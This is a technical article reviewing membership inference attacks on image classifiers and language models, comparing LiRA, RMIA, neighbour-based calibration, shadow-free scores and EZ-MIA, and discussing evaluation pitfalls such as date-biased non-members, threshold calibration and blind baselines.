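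To check whether the gain came from the weights or from the extra records, Suri and colleagues also ran black-box attacks with access to all the other records. On a smaller version of the purchase data, the better of these attacks had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra records. The black-box attacks evidently used the extra records poorly, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

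IHA also scales badly, because a model with p weights has a p × p Hessian. The logistic regression has 785 weights, so its Hessian has about 600,000 entries. The purchase network has about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has 500 million entries and needs 2 gigabytes in single precision. A ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, would need roughly 500 terabytes, and inverting a matrix takes time proportional to p³. Suri and colleagues avoided storing the matrix by using conjugate gradients, an iterative method that approximates H⁻¹g directly, and lost almost no accuracy on their small models. The tester still has to solve a separate problem for every record, and a network's Hessian can have near-zero or negative eigenvalues, which make the solution unstable unless the tester adds a correction.

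### Calibration with fewer models

RMIA, an attack from 2023, compares the record with other records from the same source and needs fewer shadow models than LiRA. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier comparisons that RMIA can find more members when shadow models are scarce but does not beat LiRA when the attacker has more than 128. Quantile regression replaces the shadow models with one small model that predicts how high the target's score would go for a similar non-member. Its developers, Bertran and colleagues, reported results competitive with LiRA at low FPRs.

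Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, estimated LiRA's OUT distribution without training any extra models. They used the target model's own scores on images similar to the one being tested. The tester can pick these neighbours from the test set or make them with an image generator. A neighbour that is too similar hides the leak, because its score rises along with the memorised image's, while one that is too different gives an uninformative score. Auditors who saved an early version of the network, from before it had memorised much, can score the neighbours on that version instead.

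The table gives TPRs in percent at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10. The neighbour column uses generated images and an early version of the network. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too far, and DP-SGD adds noise during training to limit each record's influence.

| Training | Earlier one-model method | Neighbours | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 85.0 | 97.0 |
| RelaxLoss | 1.1 | 21.5 | 69.2 |
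| DP-SGD | 0.7 | 2.5 | 12.2 |

LiRA's 97% is much higher than its earlier 8.4% because Rita and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the test images before training to make the networks memorise them. Their neighbour results are also somewhat optimistic, because they report the best of up to 36 generator settings and choose the early version that reveals the most. Even so, the neighbour method found fewer than a third as many members as LiRA under RelaxLoss, so a low result from it alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

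In a tree ensemble, a neighbour that lands in the same leaves as the record gets the same score, whether or not the record was in the training set. The test would need neighbours different enough to reach other leaves, just as ZOO's probes have to cross a threshold.

Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the choice of test records. LiRA's developers found that DP-SGD with very little noise reduced their attack to chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, despite giving almost no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Rita and colleagues tested mislabelled images, and LiRA still detected 12.2% of the members under DP-SGD. The two studies trained their networks differently, but mislabelled and unusual records generally leak most, so a test on typical records can miss this leakage.

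### LiRA on less overfitted networks

Jebreel and colleagues argue that most evaluations of LiRA use networks that are too confident on their training data. They retrained the networks with more varied augmentation, dropout and stronger weight decay, and in another version they also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The loss ratio in the table is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. The last column gives the TPR in percent at an FPR of 0.1% for the strongest of four LiRA variants, using 256 models.

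| Data and training | Training / test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 99.9 / 93.6 | 71.0 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitted | 98.8 / 94.1 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 98.7 / 97.0 | 1.36 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 96.8 / 69.3 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitted | 79.8 / 68.2 | 1.50 | 3.1 |
| Purchase records, original | 99.7 / 94.9 | 1.70 | 4.5 |
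| Purchase records, less overfitted | 96.7 / 93.2 | 1.22 | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the first change to the training barely narrowed the accuracy gap but cut the TPR by two-thirds. Jebreel and colleagues suggest using the loss ratio as a quick indicator of risk. Here, a higher ratio goes with more leakage within each dataset, but not across datasets. The original purchase network had a lower loss ratio than the less overfitted CIFAR-10 network and still leaked more.

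Part of the drop may come from the attack rather than the networks. On the less overfitted CIFAR-10 networks, the standard attack, which estimates a separate variance for each record, found 2.7% of members, while a version with one shared variance found 3.5%. A tester who kept the standard setting because it had worked best on the original networks would have found over a fifth fewer members. Jebreel and colleagues also kept the original 18 flipped and shifted queries, although the new training rotated and recoloured images as well. The attack might have found more members with queries that matched the new augmentation.

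Their second objection is that most evaluations choose the threshold using the target model's scores on records whose membership is already known. An auditor can do this, but an outsider has to set the threshold using shadow models. When Jebreel and colleagues did so for the less overfitted CIFAR-10 networks, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, the actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between networks.

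The value of an accusation also depends on π, the share of candidates who are members:

share of accusations that are correct = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

LiRA's original CIFAR-10 result was a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. At those rates, the share of flagged candidates that are members is 99% if half of all candidates are members, 90% if a tenth are, and 46% if one in a hundred is. On the less overfitted networks with shadow-based thresholds, Jebreel and colleagues measured average shares of 91% for a tenth and 67% for one in a hundred. These shares measure how far an outsider could trust the attack when it flags a candidate as a member. The TPR at a correctly set FPR is the better measure for an auditor who wants to know how much the model leaks.

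LiRA's Gaussians are also an approximation. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that the original attack assumed them to make the algorithm practical. When the IN and OUT variances differ, the ratio can fall as confidence rises. For the unusual image in the invented example, it drops below 1 once φ exceeds about 10.3, so extreme confidence would count as evidence against membership. Using the same variance for both Gaussians prevents this. The assumptions can fail more seriously on language models, where Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, found that ignoring correlations between neighbouring words can hide most of the leakage.

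Repeated runs of the same attack also identify different records as vulnerable. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier work that reran six attacks, including LiRA, with new random seeds. At an FPR of 0.1%, less than 40% of the records flagged as members in either of two runs were flagged in both. In their own experiments, ranking records by likelihood ratio was more stable than listing those above a threshold, although the very top of the ranking still changed from run to run. A tester who wants to remove or protect particular records should therefore combine the rankings from several runs.

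## Membership inference on language models: when shadow models cost too much

A language model predicts each token (a word or word fragment) in a text from the ones before it. Developers pretrain the model on a very large collection of text, mostly web pages, and may then fine-tune it on a smaller one, such as a company's emails. Membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, partly because pretraining usually uses each text only once, while fine-tuning often uses it several times.

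Pretraining collections are also far larger than image datasets. LiRA's CIFAR-10 networks trained on 25,000 images. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on up to 51 million texts from C4, a collection of web pages. One text has very little influence on such a model, so members and non-members differ much less.

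Shadow models are the usual way to detect small differences, but training them for language models takes a very large amount of compute. The largest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked had about a billion parameters and trained on 20.4 billion tokens, so training 128 shadow models of that size requires processing 2.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so at this experiment's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about a hundred times the compute for each shadow model.

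### Scores that need no shadow models

Most tests on language models use cheaper scores. An image classifier gives one probability for the correct label, whereas a language model gives one for every token, and the score has to combine them. For a text x of T tokens, let pₜ be the probability that the model gives the correct token at position t. Four common scores are:

- loss: L(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log pₜ
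- compression score: L(x) / zlib(x)
- Min-K% score: the average of −log pₜ over the k% of tokens with the lowest pₜ
- reference score: L(x) − L_ref(x)

Here zlib(x) is the text's size in bytes after compression with zlib, and L_ref is the loss of another language model that already exists. A low value of any of these scores suggests that the text is a member.

Loss can mislead on text as it does on images, because some texts are easy for any model. Suppose a repetitive licence notice has a loss of 1.0 and compresses to 200 bytes, while a diary entry has a loss of 2.5 and compresses to 900 bytes. The notice looks more like a member if we compare losses. Dividing each loss by the compressed size gives 0.0050 for the notice and 0.0028 for the diary entry, so the diary entry looks more like a member on this score. But loss is averaged per token, while compressed size grows with the length of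 the text, so longer texts also tend to get lower scores. Members and non-members should therefore have similar lengths.

Min-K% assumes that non-members contain more tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. If a five-token text has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.7, its loss is 0.76. With k = 20, the Min-K% score uses only the least likely token, the fourth, and equals 3.0. If training on the text had raised that token's probability to 0.2, the loss would fall by 0.28 and the Min-K% score by 1.39. The larger drop is not necessarily easier to detect, because a score based on a few unlikely tokens varies more between texts.

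The reference score resembles LiRA with a single shadow model, except that the tester did not choose the reference model's training data. If the reference model also trained on the text being tested, its loss on that text falls too, and part of the membership signal disappears. This overlap is hard to avoid when most developers collect their data from the web.

### Near-chance results on the Pile

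Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested these four scores on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They also tested a neighbourhood attack, which subtracts the average loss of slightly reworded copies from the text's own loss. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection with separate training and test sets. For each type of text, they drew 1,000 members from the training set and 1,000 non-members from the test set, and for the Pile as a whole they drew 10,000 of each. They cut every text to at most 200 words.

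The table gives the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model after about one pass of training on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The AUC is the chance that an attack gives a random training example a higher membership score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Whole Pile | Wikipedia | GitHub | Wikipedia, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.680 |
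| Compression | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.690 | 0.607 |
| Min-K%, k = 20 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.719 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.660 | 0.626 |
| Reference | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.796 |

GitHub code was the only type of text that gave an AUC above 0.6. Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models, and StableLM, the one in the table, worked best overall even though its training data overlapped heavily with the Pile. Averaging the scores from all eight models also worked poorly.

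They give two explanations. The first is that a single pass over a huge collection leaves little trace of any one text. In another family of models, each trained on 55 billion tokens in total, in 1 to 14 passes over its data, the attacks grew steadily stronger with the number of passes. The second is that non-members often contain the same phrases as members. On average, over 30% of the 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive words) in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared somewhere in the Pile's training set, and for GitHub the share was 77%.

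Overlap also makes it unclear what a tester should count as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in texts from the training set and applied a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary non-members. The reference attack flagged fewer than 1% of the edited texts, and the loss attack flagged none. That drop is surprisingly sharp for a one-token change in a text of up to 200 words, and the experiment is worth replicating. If the result holds, an auditor could miss a confidential document because the copy in the training set has one typing error.

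### When the dates give the answer away

The last column of the table looks like a successful attack on the same model. The members are still Wikipedia articles from before March 2020, but the non-members are articles created from August 2023 onwards. Earlier studies that chose non-members in a similar way had reported AUCs above 0.7. They chose them this way because an article newer than the model can't have been in its training set.

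This breaks the membership game's rule that both groups must come from the same source. Suppose half of the newer articles mention a year after 2020 and none of the older ones do. A blind baseline, which classifies articles without consulting any model, would reach an AUC of 0.75 just by looking for such years. Hayes and colleagues cite work by Das, Zhang and Tramèr in which blind baselines beat published membership inference attacks on foundation models.

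Duan and colleagues found that much of the attacks' apparent accuracy on Pythia came from recognising newer text. They set a threshold at which only 1% of the newer articles were wrongly flagged as members, then applied it to non-members from the Pile's own test set. The false positive rate rose to 9.8% for loss, 10.3% for Min-K% and 7.5% for the reference score.

Selecting non-members by their overlap with the training set, like selecting them by date, can raise an attack's AUC. Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members that shared at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training set. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC for loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia, and the AUC for the compression score rose from 0.690 to 0.908 on GitHub. They did this to show the effect of overlap, and they warn against using the filter to build a benchmark because the remaining non-members are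 unusually different from the training data.

That warning matters for newer results. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a company article, reports that an attack called CAMIA raised the TPR on scientific papers from 20.11% to 32.00% at an FPR of 1%. The target was the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the data came from MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released (unrelated to the 2023 vision transformer paper of the same name). A TPR of 20% at that FPR normally implies an AUC of about 0.6 or more, yet the best AUC in Duan and colleagues' ordinary test on these papers was only 0.531. Brave may have used the version of the data with low-overlap non-members. If so, CAMIA could still outperform other attacks, but its 32% would not measure how much the model leaks about its pretraining data.

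A blind baseline takes little compute. The tester trains a logistic regression on word counts to separate members from non-members, then measures its AUC on held-out texts. An AUC well above 0.5 means the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the target model. The tester can also run the attack on a language model that was trained on neither group, where it should fail.

### Four thousand models

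Near-chance results from scores that take little compute could mean that the models leak little or that the attacks are weak. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA itself, training more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. For each experiment, they took a fixed pool of C4 texts and trained every model on a different random half of it. Members and non-members therefore came from the same source, and about 64 of the 128 shadow models trained on each text. The models in the table made one pass over their training texts, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of compute.

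| Parameters | Training texts | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size because the data grew in proportion to the model. They do not have a firm explanation for the dips, though the training settings may contribute. When they trained a second 140-million-parameter model on a ten-pass schedule, the AUC after the first pass was 0.573, about 0.1 lower than for the model in the table. They attribute the gap to different learning rates at that point. When they instead trained models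 of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more.

AUC is a poor measure of confident identifications, which were rare. For the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members. There were about seven million members and seven million non-members, so the TPR was 0.010% at an FPR of 0.004%. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 2.2% of members at an even lower FPR. The 71% precision on the language model depends on half the candidates being members. If only one in a hundred were, precision at the same TPR and FPR would fall to about 2%.

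### What limited the attack

Going from 8 to 64 shadow models raised the AUC by 7.6% in relative terms, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%, so the number of shadow models was not the main limit. Hayes and colleagues also compared LiRA with RMIA. RMIA was stronger with 4 shadow models (0.643 against 0.594), the two were about equal with 16, and LiRA was stronger with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). RMIA also needs a lot of computation at low FPRs, because measuring an FPR of one in a million takes about a million comparison texts.

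The choice of signal mattered more. LiRA works best with log-odds on images. On language models, Hayes and colleagues compared the average loss of a text with the average of its logits. Loss gave an AUC of 0.678 and logits gave 0.576. Guessing gives 0.5, so using logits would have hidden more than half of the attack's advantage over guessing.

Repeated passes over the data had the largest effect.

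| Parameters | Training texts | Passes completed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million | 0.52 million | 1 | 0.604 |
| 140 million | 0.52 million | 2 | 0.864 |
| 140 million | 0.52 million | 3 | 0.944 |

Both 44-million-parameter models processed the same total number of tokens, so repetition and the smaller training set account for the difference. After 13 passes, the attack on the last model was almost perfect, but the gain was mostly at moderate FPRs. In both the 44-million-parameter experiment and the ten-pass one, the TPR at very low FPRs sometimes fell with further passes, which a tester who reports only the AUC would miss.

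A smaller training set did not always increase leakage. With a single pass over the data, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 with both 50,000 and 10 million. The run on 50,000 texts had fewer than 400 training steps, which may have been too few for the model to learn much from any text. Removing near-duplicates from C4 hardly changed the AUC, which went from 0.683 to 0.680, but only about 4% of the texts were removed.

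Training is also partly random, which can affect the result for a single text. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a different random half of the same 16.8 million texts, and attacked each one using the others as shadow models. On average, LiRA recognised a text as a member in 54.3% of the models that had trained on it, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points for a typical text. The published version, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), also reports that many of these individual decisions are statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Texts from late in training, longer texts and texts with rare words were easier to identify, so a test on short, ordinary texts from early in training will understate the leak.

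### How far the two studies agree

Duan et al. and Hayes et al. agree that a single pass over a very large collection leaves a weak membership signal and that repeated passes strengthen it. Duan et al. found that larger Pythia models, all trained on the same collection, generally leaked slightly more, and Hayes et al. found the same pattern in an experiment with a fixed set of texts. In both studies, leakage first rose and then fell as the amount of training data grew.

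They differ on how much of the near-chance result was due to the attack. The relative gains reported by Hayes and colleagues imply that LiRA had an AUC of about 0.56 with one shadow model and 0.68 with 64. The reference score, which also relies on one comparison model, reached 0.558 on the whole Pile. The models and data were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that better calibration could have revealed more leakage in Pythia too. The increase might have been small, since LiRA with all 128 shadow models still reached only 0.547 and 0.553 on two of the larger models.

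Neither study shows how much a current commercial model leaks. Such models are far larger than those studied, and their developers may repeat some sources many times in the training data. Measuring the FPR also requires non-members from the same source as the training data. A developer can hold back a random sample before training, but an outsider has trouble obtaining one. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues describe calibrating FPRs in real disputes as an unresolved problem.

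### Attacks that use only the generated text

Many commercial services return text without token probabilities, so an attacker cannot compute any of the scores above. The attacker can still give the model the beginning of a document, collect several continuations, and count how many short word sequences they share with the document's real ending. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) bases an attack on this kind of overlap. Text-only access is the closest equivalent to decision-based access in evasion attacks, and the number of continuations corresponds to the query budget.

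Verbatim copying is a poor test of membership after one pass of pretraining. Hayes and colleagues took the 713 members that LiRA identified among its top 1,000 texts and computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly. For the text easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the exact copy. Partial overlap is easier to detect, but common phrases produce it too. The blind baseline is therefore just as important for attacks that measure overlap. A tester should also compare the overlap with that of another model that did not train on the document.

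### Fine-tuning and the loss of each token

Fine-tuning makes shadow models practical again, because each one starts from the same pretrained model and needs only a short run on a small dataset. Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned 64 copies of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model for seven passes over a dataset of conversations in which people describe themselves. They put each of 10,000 test sequences, 128 tokens long, in the training sets of exactly half the models. Each model served in turn as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. They did the same with an LSTM, an older type of sequence network, which they trained from scratch.

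Ordinary LiRA averages the token losses into one number, which can hide a large change on a few tokens. Suppose training lowers the loss by 3 on each of two tokens in a name and leaves the other 126 unchanged. The average falls by only 0.047, which could be much less than it varies between shadow models. Rossi and colleagues instead keep all 128 losses and fit a multivariate Gaussian to them, with a mean for each token and a covariance matrix that describes how the losses vary together.

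The matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 32 models, so they blended the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance for every token and no correlations. They also tried ignoring the correlations altogether and using the same variances for members and non-members. The table gives the TPR, in percent, at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Treatment of the token losses | Pythia | LSTM |
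|---|---|---|
| Average, separate variances (ordinary LiRA) | 2.72 | 0.01 |
| Average, shared variance | 4.09 | 0.01 |
| One per token, no correlations, shared variances | 20.72 | 0.04 |
| One per token, with correlations, shared covariance | 18.81 | 0.87 |

On Pythia, nearly all the improvement came from keeping the tokens separate, and the correlations added nothing at this FPR. On the LSTM, the correlations accounted for most of a small gain. The best method also depends on the number of shadow models. With fewer than 16, the average loss with a shared variance worked slightly better than the more detailed methods, but it stopped improving at 32, while the others kept improving.

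The most detailed method can fail badly. When the test sequences were random tokens, which models memorise easily, the LSTM's TPR was 95% without correlations, 31% with a shared covariance and 0.03% with separate covariances for members and non-members. A tester who ran only the last version would have called the model private. Running several versions on the same shadow models takes almost no extra computation.

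### A training-free attack on fine-tuned models

An attacker who cannot train shadow models may still have the pretrained model from which the target was fine-tuned, since many developers start from public models. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) use that pretrained model as the reference in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. Their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the tokens for which the target's top prediction is wrong. They argue that tokens the target gets right reveal little, because both models often give them a high probability. Where the target is wrong, training on a text can raise the correct token's probability without making it the top prediction.

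For each of these tokens, the attack computes

δₜ = log pₜ(target) − log pₜ(pretrained)

and the score is the sum of the positive differences divided by the total size of the negative ones. If the differences are 0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, the score is 1.4/0.5 = 2.8, and a high score suggests a member. Doubling every difference leaves the score unchanged, which makes it easier to compare predictable texts with unpredictable ones. The attack runs each text once through each model.

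Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes and tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of three datasets. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, their attack, EZ-MIA, had a true-positive rate of 66.3% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at 0.1%. SPV-MIA, the strongest earlier attack they ran, reached 17.5% and 1.8% at the same false-positive rates. On XSum news articles, EZ-MIA reached 82.6% and 33.1%. They describe the members and non-members as disjoint, but this does not guarantee a random split, so a blind baseline would make these figures more convincing.

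The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains small additional matrices. On XSum, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning cut the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 82.6% to 1.5% on GPT-2, from 98.6% to 7.7% on the larger GPT-2-XL, and from 99.0% to 17.6% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. If only GPT-2 had been tested, LoRA would have seemed to remove the leak almost entirely.

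Even the 1.5% is only a lower bound on what a stronger attack could find. Ilić and colleagues compared EZ-MIA with other attacks that don't train shadow models on random subsets of the private data. Each of their models took less than an hour to fine-tune and evaluate on one GPU, so an auditor with the training data could build 64 shadow models in under 64 GPU-hours. The auditor could then run LiRA on the LoRA models before calling them private.
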